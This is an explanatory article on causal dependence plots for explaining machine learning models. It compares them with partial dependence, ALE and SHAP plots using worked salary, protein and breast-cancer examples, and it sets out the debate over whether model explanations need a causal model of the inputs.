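# Causal Dependence Plots: Joshua Loftus, Lucius Bynum and Sakina Hansen on explaining machine learning models

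## What do standard explanation plots assume about the other inputs?

Standard explanation plots show how a machine learning model's prediction changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. In the world, however, the inputs often cause one another. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen therefore propose causal dependence plots (*Causal Dependence Plots*, NeurIPS 2024), which show how the prediction changes when an input changes and the inputs it causes change with it.

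### One input at a time

The models take a list of facts about a case and return a number, called the prediction. In the paper's running example, a model predicts the average starting salary of a school's graduates from two inputs, the parents' income and the school's funding. The outcome is the salary the graduates actually earn. The model is a black box, meaning that an analyst can vary its inputs and see its predictions but cannot look at its internal structure.

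Suppose the analyst wants to know how the predicted salary depends on parental income. The natural choice is to plot the prediction against income. But the model also requires a value for funding, and the shape of the curve can depend heavily on which value the analyst supplies.

The oldest of the standard answers comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, which introduced the partial dependence plot (PDP). The analyst starts with a set of cases, the explanatory dataset, which need not be the data that trained the model. For some income v, the analyst writes v into every case in place of its own income, leaves all the other inputs at their observed values, queries the model on each altered case and averages the predictions. Repeating this along a grid of incomes gives the curve:

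PDP(v) = (1/n) × [ f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ) ]

Here f is the model, n is the number of cases, and rᵢ stands for the observed values of all the other inputs in case i. The average uses the same r's at every v, so it treats the other inputs as independent of the one on the axis. The curve also depends on the chosen cases as well as the model. In a companion paper on auditing, Hansen and Loftus (2023) warn that an unrepresentative dataset can lead an auditor to wrong conclusions about the world.

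Friedman had a good reason for leaving the other inputs unchanged. The obvious alternative, averaging the predictions over only those cases whose income is actually close to v, would mix up the model's use of income with the association between income and funding. A model that ignored income would still produce a rising curve, because schools with richer parents tend to have more money. The PDP avoids this. Friedman showed that if the model is a sum or a product of one part that involves only income and another that involves only the remaining inputs, the PDP describes the income part completely. For other models, Friedman claimed only that the average is a useful summary as long as the curve's shape does not vary too much with the values of the other inputs.

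In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rose steeply with one input when another input was positive and fell just as steeply when it was negative. The PDP of a model trained on these data was nearly flat, as if the input did not matter. They then drew a separate line for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which made the rising and falling patterns visible. The PDP is the average of these curves. Each ICE curve still holds the case's other inputs at their observed values, so ICE curves address only the problem of averaging.

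### Two later methods

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots address a different weakness. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016; journal version with Jingyu Zhu, 2020) illustrates it with 200 cases whose two inputs lie almost on a straight line, x₂ ≈ x₁. Computing the PDP at x₁ = 0.3 means combining 0.3 with every observed value of x₂, including values near 1. No case in the data has such a combination, so a flexible model such as a regression tree makes unreliable predictions there, but the PDP gives them the same weight in its average as all the others.

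To draw an ALE plot, the analyst cuts the range of the input into short intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a recent paper on rule-based prediction, uses 20 for each continuous input. For every case that falls in an interval, the analyst queries the model twice, once with the input at the interval's lower edge and once at its upper edge, with the case's other inputs at their observed values both times. The difference is the local effect for that case. Averaging the differences within each interval, adding the averages up from left to right and shifting the result so that its mean is zero gives the plot:

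ALE(v) = sum over intervals k up to v of { average over cases i in interval k of [ f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ) ] } − constant

where zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of interval k. All the queries now stay close to real cases. Typical funding does differ from one interval to the next, because different schools sit in each, but that difference never enters the sum. Only the two queries within an interval count, and between those two the funding stays put. So ALE holds the other inputs fixed too, in many small steps where the PDP does it in one large one.

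SHAP starts from a single prediction and divides it among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, begin with the average prediction, which is the best guess about a case when none of its inputs are known, then reveal the inputs one after another and credit each with the change it brings. The order of revealing affects the credits, so they average over all orders, a rule that game theorists call the Shapley value. With two inputs there are two orders, and the share of income is

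½ × [ E(f | income) − E(f) ] + ½ × [ f(income, funding) − E(f | funding) ]

where E(f) is the average prediction and E(f | income) is the average over cases with that income. The second expression is where the other inputs come in. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, the average should run over the funding levels that go with the given income. That is often hard to estimate, and one of the simplifications they offer is to average over all funding levels, as if the inputs were independent. Under that simplification the share of income in a linear model is just its coefficient times the distance of the case's income from the mean, and funding drops out altogether. Plotting the shares of many cases against their incomes gives a SHAP feature plot, which can stand next to a PDP.

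### The fundamental problem

Standard explanation plots share a difficulty that Loftus and colleagues call the fundamental problem of univariate explanations. The plot has one horizontal axis but the model has many inputs, so whoever draws the plot must decide how to treat the other inputs as the plotted one changes. Most existing methods leave them unchanged, which is also a decision.

Sometimes it is impossible to change one input while holding the others fixed. Analysts often give a model both x and x² as inputs so that it can fit a curve, but x can't move from 2 to 3 while x² stays at 4. The same problem arises with gross domestic product (GDP), population and GDP per capita, since any two of them determine the third. The software will still pass the model a country whose GDP has doubled while its population and GDP per capita have not changed, and the model will return a number. If a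 model's prediction is x + x², its PDP and ALE plot for x are both straight lines, because both methods change x while holding x² fixed, even though the predictions for actual cases lie on a parabola.

In other examples the combination is possible but unrealistic. The salary example is a simulation in which school funding F equals twice the cube of parental income P, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 (the units are arbitrary). Consider a school with P = 1 and F = 2.1. To draw its ICE curve at P = 0.5, the analyst queries the model on a school with an income of 0.5 and funding of 2.1. But schools at that income have funding of about 0.25, and 2.1 is more than nine standard deviations above that, so the simulation would almost never produce such a school. Someone who wants to know what the model would predict if the parents were poorer gets an answer about a school where the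 parents became poorer but funding stayed the same.

One could try to fix this with statistics alone, by pairing each income only with the funding levels that usually accompany it. Researchers still disagree about that choice. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when inputs are highly correlated, importance scores that ignore the correlation often differ drastically from scores that follow it, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings. A correlation also doesn't show which variable causes the other. The analyst needs to know this because a rise in parental income may well bring a school more money, while a government grant to the school doesn't raise the parents' pay.

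### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a way of writing that knowledge down. It has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. For the salary example the equations are:

- P = a random number between 0 and 1.5
- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

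S is the real average salary. A graph can show the same relationships without the exact formulas, using an arrow from each cause to its effect: P → F, P → S and F → S. The arrows cannot form a loop. Income affects salary both directly and through funding. A variable between a cause and its effect, like F, is called a mediator. In these invented equations, income lowers salary directly (the −P² term) but raises it through funding.

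An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the effects follow. For example, do(P = 0.5) replaces the equation for P with the constant 0.5 and leaves the other equations as they are, so F and then S change. Variables upstream do not change, which makes setting a value different from observing it. Someone who observes a school with F = 2 can infer that its parental income is probably close to 1, but would learn nothing about the parents by setting F to 2, because no arrow runs from funding to income. More general interventions replace an equation with a different equation, which can represent a policy that changes how schools get their money.

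A counterfactual applies an intervention to a particular case. For example, given what we know about this school, what would its funding have been if the parents had earned less? The three steps of the calculation are abduction, action and prediction. We can show them with just two variables, using the school with P = 1 and F = 2.1 again.

1. Abduction: infer the case's noise. The equation gives 2.1 = 2 × 1³ + noise, so the noise is 0.1. For reasons outside the model, this school gets slightly more money than its parents' income would suggest.
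2. Action: change the variable. Set P to 0.5.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same noise. F = 2 × 0.5³ + 0.1 = 0.35.

Keeping the noise at 0.1 means the result describes the same school under different circumstances rather than a different school with poorer parents. In this example, the noise can be calculated exactly from the data. When it can't be, the analyst uses a probability distribution over its possible values. The analyst now has a second candidate for the query at P = 0.5, with funding at 0.35 instead of the 2.1 used in the ICE curve.

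### The proposal and the expected harms

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen argue that the analyst should set the other inputs using an explicit causal model of those inputs, working out their counterfactual values before querying the black box. The reason, according to the 2023 preprint of *Causal Dependence Plots*, is that "causal conclusions require causal assumptions." In the slides for a talk, *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, they separate two easily confused questions. Regression coefficients and PDPs address the first, "What does this model do with xj?", by holding the other inputs constant. The three designed causal dependence plots for the second, "How does this model depend on xj?", which includes the real-world dependence between the inputs. The proposal fits Loftus's aim for all of this research, described in *Doing Ethical Data Science*, of leaving human judgment in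 the analysis but making it transparent and open to scrutiny.

Loftus and colleagues argue that if inputs cause one another and an explanation doesn't account for this, regulators may make wrong decisions about an algorithm, and organisations may put resources in the wrong place based on its predictions. An auditor could clear a discriminatory model or condemn a fair one. In science, where researchers use trained models to find hypotheses, a flawed plot can lead them to pursue a spurious hypothesis or miss a real one. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen consider these risks serious enough that "the causal validity of model explanations should be a top priority." They expect these harms but don't document cases of them in the paper. The tools are widely used. According to the slides, Friedman's 2001 paper has more than 26,000 citations, though this surely overstates interest in its plots because the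 paper also introduced gradient boosting, a very popular way of building predictive models.

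## How is a causal dependence plot built, and what does each kind show?

A causal dependence plot looks like a PDP drawn with its ICE curves. One input is on the horizontal axis and the prediction is on the vertical axis, with a thin curve for each case and a thick one for the average. The plot differs only in how it treats the other inputs. Loftus and colleagues define several kinds, based on which of the other inputs may respond when the plotted one changes.

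### The algorithm

Before computing anything, the analyst chooses four things:

1. An explanatory causal model. This is a structural causal model of the inputs, plus the prediction as a further variable. Each input that the black box uses gets an arrow to the prediction, and the black box itself serves as the prediction's equation. The noise term for the prediction is zero, because the same inputs always give the same prediction.
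2. An intervention, usually do(X = v), on the input of interest.
3. An explanatory dataset. If the analyst has none, the causal model can generate one.
4. A grid of values v for the horizontal axis, normally spanning the range of the input in the dataset.

For every case and every grid value, the analyst works out what the case's inputs would be under the intervention, using abduction, action and prediction. The analyst then queries the black box with those inputs and records the result. Joining up one case's predictions gives its individual curve, and averaging over the cases gives the main curve:

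CDP(v) = (1/n) × [ f(x₁*(v)) + f(x₂*(v)) + … + f(xₙ*(v)) ]

Here xᵢ*(v) denotes all the inputs of case i after the intervention. The other inputs can change with v, whereas in the PDP formula they are fixed at rᵢ. Both plots need the same number of queries, which is 10,000 for 200 cases and 50 grid values.

The causal model has to cover the plotted input's descendants, meaning everything the input causes, directly or through other variables. It can leave out the real outcome, because the plot uses only predictions. It also needs no equations for inputs that the plotted one does not affect, because those keep their observed values.

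The general definition allows any family of interventions that varies with a single number, so the horizontal axis can show something other than the value of an input. In the school example, it could show the share of local funding that a government replaces with equal grants, and the plot would show how predicted salaries change as that share rises.

### Four kinds of plot

The total dependence plot is the most direct use of the algorithm. The analyst sets the input and lets all its descendants respond.

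For a natural direct dependence plot, the analyst sets the input but keeps every descendant at its observed value. For a natural indirect dependence plot, the analyst sets the input, lets its descendants respond, and then returns the input to its observed value while leaving the descendants at their new values. For a partially controlled dependence plot, the analyst fixes some of the other variables at chosen values, the same for every case, and lets the rest respond.

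The salary example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the black box has learned the salary equation exactly, so that it predicts F − P² from parental income P and school funding F. (Loftus and colleagues plot models fitted to simulated data. The figures below follow from their equations but do not appear in the paper.) The school with P = 1 and F = 2.1 has a predicted salary of 2.1 − 1² = 1.1. Abduction gave it a funding noise of 0.1, so at P = 0.5 its funding would be 0.35. Setting P to 0.5 then leads to three different queries:

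| Plot | Income in the query | Funding in the query | Prediction | Change from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Natural direct | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.85 | +0.75 |
| Natural indirect | 1 | 0.35 | −0.65 | −1.75 |

Each of the three predictions is the correct answer to a different question. If the parents became poorer and the school's budget shrank as a result, the predicted salary would fall by 1.00. If the parents became poorer but a government kept the school's budget at its present level, the predicted salary would rise by 0.75, because income directly lowers salary in these invented equations. The indirect prediction is for a school that loses the same funding while the parents' income stays the same.

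Repeating the calculation along the axis gives this school's curves: 2p³ + 0.1 − p² for total dependence, 2.1 − p² for direct and 2p³ − 0.9 for indirect. All three equal 1.1 at p = 1, the school's actual income, because nothing has changed there.

In a large dataset generated from the same equations, the noise averages to zero, so the total curve is 2p³ − p². It starts at 0, dips to about −0.04 at p = 1/3, returns to 0 at p = 1/2 and then climbs to 4.5 at the top of the income range. The direct curve is 1.6875 − p², where 1.6875 is the average funding of all schools (twice the mean of P³ for P uniform between 0 and 1.5). It falls across the whole income range, from 1.69 to −0.56. When funding changes with parents' income, the model predicts higher salaries where parents are richer over most of the range, but an analyst who saw only the direct curve would conclude the opposite.

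In a partially controlled plot with funding fixed at 1, every school has the same curve, 1 − p². The control can be partial when there are several mediators. For example, in a simulation in the paper's appendix, one input affects the outcome directly and through two mediators, so an analyst could hold one mediator constant and let the other respond.

The names come from mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through intermediate variables. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) explains the difference between "natural" and "controlled" using a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin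 fixed at a normal dose is positive.

The same patient shows why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is zero as well, yet this patient recovers when given the drug. In the salary table the changes add up (0.75 − 1.75 = −1.00), but only because the predictor is a sum of one part that depends on income and another that depends on funding. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change.

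### Why a PDP shows natural direct dependence

The direct query in the table, an income of 0.5 with funding of 2.1, is also the ICE query from the previous section. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen prove in Theorem 2.10 that a PDP with its ICE curves is always identical to the natural direct dependence plot for the same model, dataset and input.

The proof compares the two queries for an arbitrary case i and grid value v.

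1. For the ICE curve, the analyst writes v in place of the case's own value of the plotted input and keeps all the other inputs as observed.
2. For the natural direct curve, the analyst starts with the intervention do(X = v). This sets the plotted input to v and may change its descendants. Inputs that are not descendants keep their observed values.
3. The analyst then resets each descendant to its observed value. Now every input except the plotted one is as observed, and the plotted one equals v.
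4. Both procedures therefore send the same inputs to the black box and get the same prediction. Since this holds for every case and every v, the individual curves coincide, and so do their averages.

The causal model drops out of the result. It can influence the query only by changing the descendants, and the analyst overwrites exactly those changes. Suppose someone wrongly believed that funding equals ten times income. Setting P to 0.5 would move the school's funding to some wrong value, but the reset would bring it back to 2.1. Someone who believed that funding causes income, instead of the other way round, would have nothing to reset and would also query the model at 2.1. (If the causal model draws noise terms at random, as some Bayesian ones do, individual curves can vary between draws. In that case the ICE curve equals their expected value.)

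In the 2023 preprint, Loftus and colleagues stated the result for data drawn from the causal model itself. The published theorem drops that condition. They describe it as the first universally valid causal interpretation of PDPs, but credit Cox (2018) with noticing the association earlier. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) also came close to the same result. It distinguishes the numbers that enter an algorithm from the real features they describe. Someone can then change one number without changing the others, whatever the causal relations in the world, and a PDP plots the average prediction after such a change. That paper used the argument to decide how to compute Shapley values.

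The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of natural direct dependence. It is useful because it links a plot many people already use to a precise causal question. But the answer can still be of little practical interest, for example when the question is about changing x while holding x² fixed.

Total dependence plots do depend on the causal model. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables …"*, gives an example with two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The black box returns X₂. If X₁ has no effect on X₂, changing X₁ does not change the prediction. But the same data could arise if X₂ was produced by multiplying X₁ by a hidden random sign, and then flipping X₁ would flip the prediction for every case. The natural direct curves are flat in both versions. In the second version, the total curves slope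 upwards for half the cases and downwards for the other half, so their average is also flat and the difference shows only in the individual curves. Loftus and colleagues therefore recommend displaying individual curves, which their software does by default.

### From the prediction to the outcome

Theorem 2.10 concerns the model's prediction, so if a model has learned something false about salaries, its natural direct dependence plot will accurately show that false relationship. An older result connects PDPs with the real outcome, but it requires more assumptions.

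Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula for the PDP matches one that Pearl had published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. With Y as the real outcome and R as the other inputs, Pearl's formula is

E[ Y | do(X = v) ] = average over r of E[ Y | X = v, R = r ]

The left side is the average outcome if someone set X to v for the whole population. The right side contains the average outcome among cases with X = v and R = r, which a good predictive model approximates. Replacing that average with the model's prediction f(v, r) gives the PDP. Under the right conditions, a PDP therefore shows the total effect of X on the real outcome.

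The formula holds if R satisfies the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- No variable in R is a descendant of X.
- R blocks every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is a sequence of arrows connecting X and Y, in whatever directions they point, that begins with an arrow into X.

R blocks a path if the path contains a chain (a → m → b) or a fork (a ← m → b) whose middle variable m is in R. It also blocks a path that contains a collider (a → m ← b) if neither m nor any descendant of m is in R. Roughly, the other inputs must account for every common cause of X and the outcome and include nothing that X affects.

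In the salary example, the criterion holds for funding because income is not a descendant of funding and blocks the only back-door path, F ← P → S. With the exact predictor, the PDP for funding is v − 0.75 (0.75 is the mean of P²), which is the average salary that would result from setting every school's funding to v. At v = 2 that is 1.25. Graduates of schools that happen to have funding of 2 earn only about 1 on average, because their parents are richer than average and income has a negative direct effect. The PDP correctly removes this difference. The criterion fails for income because funding is a descendant of income. The PDP for income shows the direct effect, which falls, while the total effect mostly rises.

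Zhao and Hastie found a similar reversal in data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, and they took this as the total effect because other variables are unlikely to determine an area's location. But the ICE curves of a random forest slope downwards, mainly for areas very close to the centres. They suggest that buyers pay more for a central house when districts are otherwise alike, but that something else about central districts, such as crime, lowers prices. For air pollution, they assumed that the back-door criterion holds. In the PDPs, prices appear not to respond to nitrogen oxides until concentrations reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop, and they warn against using such plots in place of a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational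 study.

Simulations allow a cleaner check because the true effect is known. In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen trained random forests on data from five causal structures, with three noise levels and three sample sizes for each, and compared the PDPs with the true effect of intervening. When the back-door criterion held, the PDPs matched the true effect well except at the extremes of the input, where data are sparse. In one structure where the criterion failed, X affected the outcome only through a mediator that the model also used. The true effect sloped upwards, but the PDPs sloped downwards in four of the nine combinations of noise level and sample size. In theory the PDPs should have been flat, because X had no direct effect, and Dassen could not explain the remaining trend. In another structure where the criterion failed, X acted both directly and through the mediator, and the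 PDPs rose much less steeply than the true effect.

The results of Loftus and colleagues and of Zhao and Hastie coincide when the plotted input has no descendants among the other inputs. Changing that input then leaves the others unchanged, so the total and natural direct plots are the same and the PDP shows both. To interpret the PDP as showing effects on the actual outcome, not just on the model's predictions, the analyst still needs an accurate model and inputs that block the back-door paths.

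### ALE plots and the reference value

In the slides of a 2024 webinar about the paper that introduced ALE plots, Zhao matched the PDP with the adjustment formula above and the ALE plot with the natural direct effect. Theorem 2.10 instead matches the PDP with the natural direct effect, but it uses a different version of that effect.

Pearl's definition needs a reference value. For an input that is either 0 or 1, with 0 as the reference, it is

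natural direct effect = E[ f(1, M₀) − f(0, M₀) ]

where M₀ is the value the mediator would take if the input were 0. For cases whose input really is 0, M₀ is simply the observed value. For the others it is a counterfactual. If the input and the mediator have no common cause, the cases at 0 are representative of everyone in this respect, and the effect equals the average of f(1, m) − f(0, m) over those cases alone. Zhao points out that this average is the ALE plot's difference between 0 and 1.

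The PDP's difference averages the same expression over all cases, including those with an input of 1, whose observed mediators already reflect that value.

An invented example shows the gap. Half of a group of schools have poor parents (coded 0) and funding of 1, and the other half have rich parents (coded 1) and funding of 3. The black box multiplies the two inputs, so going from poor to rich at constant funding raises the prediction by the amount of the funding. With poor as the reference, Pearl's effect is therefore 1, and so is the ALE difference. The PDP averages the increase over all the schools, 1 for the poor ones and 3 for the rich ones, and gives 2. If the analyst drew the PDP from the poor schools only, it would also give 1.

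For a continuous input, Zhao describes the ALE plot as showing an "accumulated local" natural direct effect. The reference value moves along the axis, since Apley's method takes each slope from nearby cases. If the black box in the original salary example multiplies income by funding, the PDP rises by 1.69 as income goes from 0 to 1, since its slope is the average funding of all schools. The ALE plot rises by only 0.5, because schools at low incomes have little funding. Pearl's natural direct effect for a single step from 0 to 1 is zero, since schools at an income of 0 have no funding on average.

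Each individual curve in a natural direct dependence plot matches Pearl's definition, with the case's own observed value as the reference. The average curve mixes these references, one for each observed value in the dataset. Theorem 2.10 is correct under the paper's definition, and it needs no assumption about confounding because every mediator value comes directly from the data. But the difference between two points on a PDP is not generally Pearl's average effect of moving the input from one value to the other. The two are equal when the input's direct effect does not depend on the mediator, as with the predictor F − P², where the PDP and the ALE plot have the same shape.

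## Does explaining a model require a causal model of its inputs?

An analyst can draw a partial dependence plot without knowing how the inputs affect one another, but a total dependence plot requires a causal model of the inputs, which is often uncertain. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen defend the extra assumptions with examples in which the two plots lead to different conclusions. Other researchers hold that explaining a machine learning model requires no such assumptions, because the model is a program and anyone can find out what it does by changing its inputs.

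### Where the plots disagree

In the salary simulation, Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and compared four plots of its dependence on parental income. The total dependence plot rises steeply, while the PDP, the ALE plot and the SHAP feature plot rise less steeply. Someone who saw only the PDP might conclude that parental income hardly matters below a value of 1.

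The forest's direct curve also rises, although the direct effect of income on salary is negative in the simulated world. This is probably because income and funding rise together in the training data, so the trees can use income partly as a stand-in for funding. Loftus and colleagues write in their slides that "Explaining a model is not the same as explaining the world," and here the PDP accurately shows how the forest's predictions change with income, but not income's direct effect on salary.

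A standard check misses the problem because the forest's errors show no trend against income or funding. Loftus and colleagues found a trend when they drew a total dependence plot of the errors, but found none for a predictor with the correct causal form. Plotting errors this way is the only application in which the causal model must include the real outcome.

Another comparison uses real measurements of proteins and phospholipids in human cells. The data come with a published causal graph, in which Loftus and colleagues set the direction of one arrow to avoid a loop. They trained a small neural network to predict the level of one protein, p44/42, and plotted the prediction against another, PKA. The prediction rises with PKA in the total dependence plot and falls in the PDP, ALE and SHAP plots. A biologist looking for a way to raise p44/42 could draw opposite conclusions from different plots.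 The experiment can't show which conclusion would be right about cells, because Loftus and colleagues did not compare the curves with the effect of actually altering PKA. They say the biology is not their focus.

### Wrong predictors and wrong graphs

A causal dependence plot can mislead because the black box is a poor model of the world or because the causal model is wrong. A simulation in the paper's appendix covers both. Its equations, with standard normal noise throughout, are:

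- X = noise
- M₁ = ½X³ + noise
- M₂ = ¼X³ + noise
- Y = M₁² + M₂² − ½X² + noise

Loftus and colleagues fitted one predictor with the correct form and another by linear regression, which cannot represent the squared terms. With unlimited data, the regression would find slopes of zero, since Y is on average the same at X = 2 and X = −2. Its plots would all be flat, correctly describing a useless predictor.

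They then kept the good predictor but used a wrong causal model, M₁ → X → M₂, in which M₁ causes X instead of being an effect of it. Under this model, setting X leaves M₁ at its observed value. The paper shows curves without the numbers below, which follow from the equations if the predictor has learned Y exactly. As X goes from 0 to 2, the average prediction rises from 2 to 20 under the true causal model, but only from 5.75 to 7.75 under the wrong one. The PDP falls by 2 under either causal model.

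Analysts rarely know the true graph for real data. For the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest to classify breast masses as benign or malignant from ratings of their cells, and learned the graph with the PC algorithm. This algorithm connects every pair of variables, then deletes a connection if statistical tests find the two variables independent given some of the others. It then works out as many arrow directions as the pattern of independence allows. In this case, it could not determine the direction of the connection between cell size and cell shape.

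Loftus and colleagues therefore drew the plots for cell shape three times, with shape causing size, with size causing shape, and with no edge between them. The algorithm's output connects the two, so the third version departs from it. The conclusion changed across the versions, particularly in the total dependence plot. If shape causes size, setting shape also changes size, and the forest's predictions reflect both changes. The direct dependence curve is a PDP, so it is the same in all three versions.

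One way to show doubt about the causal model is to draw the plot under every candidate model and shade the area between the curves. In the salary example, the candidates were the original model and one in which parental income has no effect on funding. Under the second model, the total curve coincides with the direct curve. With the exact predictor from the previous section, the shaded band would run from −0.56 to 4.5 at the top of the income range.

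These bands cover only the graphs that the analyst listed, so the true curve can lie outside them if all of those graphs are wrong. Loftus and colleagues point out that the bands are not confidence regions. A 95% confidence region comes from a procedure that captures the true curve in 95% of repeated samples, and no such rate applies to the bands. The paper also reports no error bars, on the grounds that statisticians have not agreed on a method for effects of this kind.

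Loftus and colleagues concede that a fully specified causal model can be a strong assumption. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, mention the plots in one sentence and raise the same difficulty, that the causal model can be hard to identify in real applications. Loftus and colleagues respond that a PDP also needs outside information, an explanatory dataset that may not match the population of interest, so every method can fail in this way. But a total dependence plot needs both the dataset and the causal model, so it has one more way to fail. An analyst can also compare a dataset with the population, but often can't determine the direction of a causal arrow from data alone.

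The evidence is visual and comes from a few simulations and two real datasets, all tabular. The study involved no users, so it can't show whether people read the plots correctly or make better decisions with them.

### The case for leaving the world out

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, researchers at Amazon, argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that explaining a model doesn't require a causal model of its inputs. The paper is about SHAP, whose values are called conditional if they average over the cases that match the revealed inputs, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition, and marginal if they average over all cases, as in the simplification. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version was the right definition from the start.

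Their example is a model with two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1. The average prediction across both cases is ½, so SHAP divides a difference of ½ between the inputs.

- Suppose x₁ comes first. The expected prediction jumps from ½ to 1, and revealing x₂ adds nothing. The conditional and marginal methods agree on this.
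- Suppose x₂ comes first. The conditional method averages over the cases with x₂ = 1. They all have x₁ = 1 too, so the expected prediction jumps to 1 and x₂ gets the whole ½. The marginal method writes x₂ = 1 into every case and leaves x₁ alone. The expected prediction stays at ½, and x₂ gets nothing.

Averaged over the two orders, the conditional method gives ¼ to each input, while the marginal method gives ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂. An input can therefore have a nonzero conditional value even if the model doesn't use it.

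The argument for the marginal method is itself causal. It rests on their distinction between real features and the numbers that enter a program: a person can overwrite a school's funding figure without touching the school. If someone fixes a set T of inputs at chosen values x_T in this way, then

E[ output | do(inputs in T = x_T) ] = average over all cases of f(x_T, the other inputs)

The right side is the marginal average. Knowing that the inputs cause the output is "the only causal knowledge needed", however the features affect one another in the world. This is a considerable practical advantage because nobody has to specify a causal graph, which could be wrong.

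Their experiments add less than their argument does. On simulated data and on smartphone motion data, they found that marginal values came closer to the correct answer than conditional ones. But they used linear models and defined the correct answer as an input's coefficient times its distance from the mean. For a linear model that is exactly the marginal value, so conditional values couldn't have come closer.

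Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Conditional values require extra modelling of how the inputs relate to one another, while marginal values, like PDPs, depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) favors the marginal method. Rozenfeld shows that, with two inputs, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal explanations, one that assumes x₁ causes x₂ and one that assumes the reverse. The conditional method therefore treats a correlation as causation in both directions. But Rozenfeld attributes the problems of both methods to missing causal information, and thinks researchers should welcome attempts to supply it.

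### Changing a number or changing the world

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) treat a model's inputs as the real features they represent. In their version of SHAP, revealing an input means setting the real feature and letting its effects on the other inputs follow. Their example is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature and effectively ignores the season. It is 13 °C on two days, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal Shapley values capture only direct effects, so they give the season no credit and explain both days the same way, even though 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values give the season some of the credit because it affects the temperature.

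Applying this definition to the two identical inputs gives answers that depend on why they are identical:

| Method | Credit for x₁ (used) | Credit for x₂ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ¼ | ¼ |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | ½ | 0 |
| Causal, if a hidden variable causes both | ½ | 0 |

If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ in the world changes the prediction. The total dependence plot for x₂ would rise from 0 to 1, while the PDP would stay flat. In the other two situations, changing x₂ has no effect on the prediction, but the conditional method still assigns credit to x₂. Heskes and colleagues agree with Janzing and colleagues on that point.

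The random-sign example from the previous section supports a similar point about plots, because the same data and black box are compatible both with X₁ not affecting the prediction and with X₁ flipping it in every case. Zhao concludes that explanations of black boxes are "really meaningful only when they are causal". The analysis by Janzing and colleagues is also causal, and it correctly implies that overwriting the number X₁ changes nothing in either version of the example, so this doesn't refute them.

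The two sides seem to me to be intervening at different points in the same chain, which runs from features to numbers to output.

Janzing and colleagues change the numbers given to the model directly, whereas Loftus and colleagues change the real-world features those numbers record, which also changes any other features they affect. An engineer checking how a program uses a field wants to know what happens when that number changes alone. A school asking how its predicted salary would change if local parents became poorer also needs to account for its budget, which would shrink too and change another of the model's inputs. Loftus distinguishes what a model does with an input from how it depends on that input. A causal model of the inputs is needed to explain how predictions respond to events in the world, but not to explain the program itself.

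A correct causal model also partly eases the catch-22. When the analyst sets parental income, the causal model adjusts funding to match, so the query stays realistic. But funding doesn't affect any other input, so its total dependence plot is just a PDP, which still pairs very high funding with very low parental income.

The remaining dispute is about which question people usually have in mind. In *Position*, a paper advocating "scientific pragmatism", Loftus (2024) argues that people generally want causal conclusions and act on them even when their models are only predictive. The evidence comes mostly from surveys of medical research. In one survey of 1,170 articles from 18 health journals, few studies declared an interest in causal effects, yet 60.3% of the discussion sections recommended some action.

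Loftus argues that researchers should state their causal assumptions, because leaving them unstated passes the causal conclusion on to readers, who know less about the limits of the method. Loftus also argues that critics should judge a causal model by its usefulness for a purpose, as engineers can use classical mechanics for cars although it is strictly false. Loftus describes the claim about passing on responsibility as speculative, and the surveys cover researchers who write health papers, not readers of explanation plots.

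Advice to practitioners can confuse the two questions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says a PDP shows what the model would predict on average if a feature "was set to a specific value for everyone", which is an intervention. It also warns against using PDPs to answer causal questions, on the grounds that they show only association. The warning is right about effects on patients' health, but a PDP does show a causal effect on the model's prediction.

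### Where the causal graph comes from

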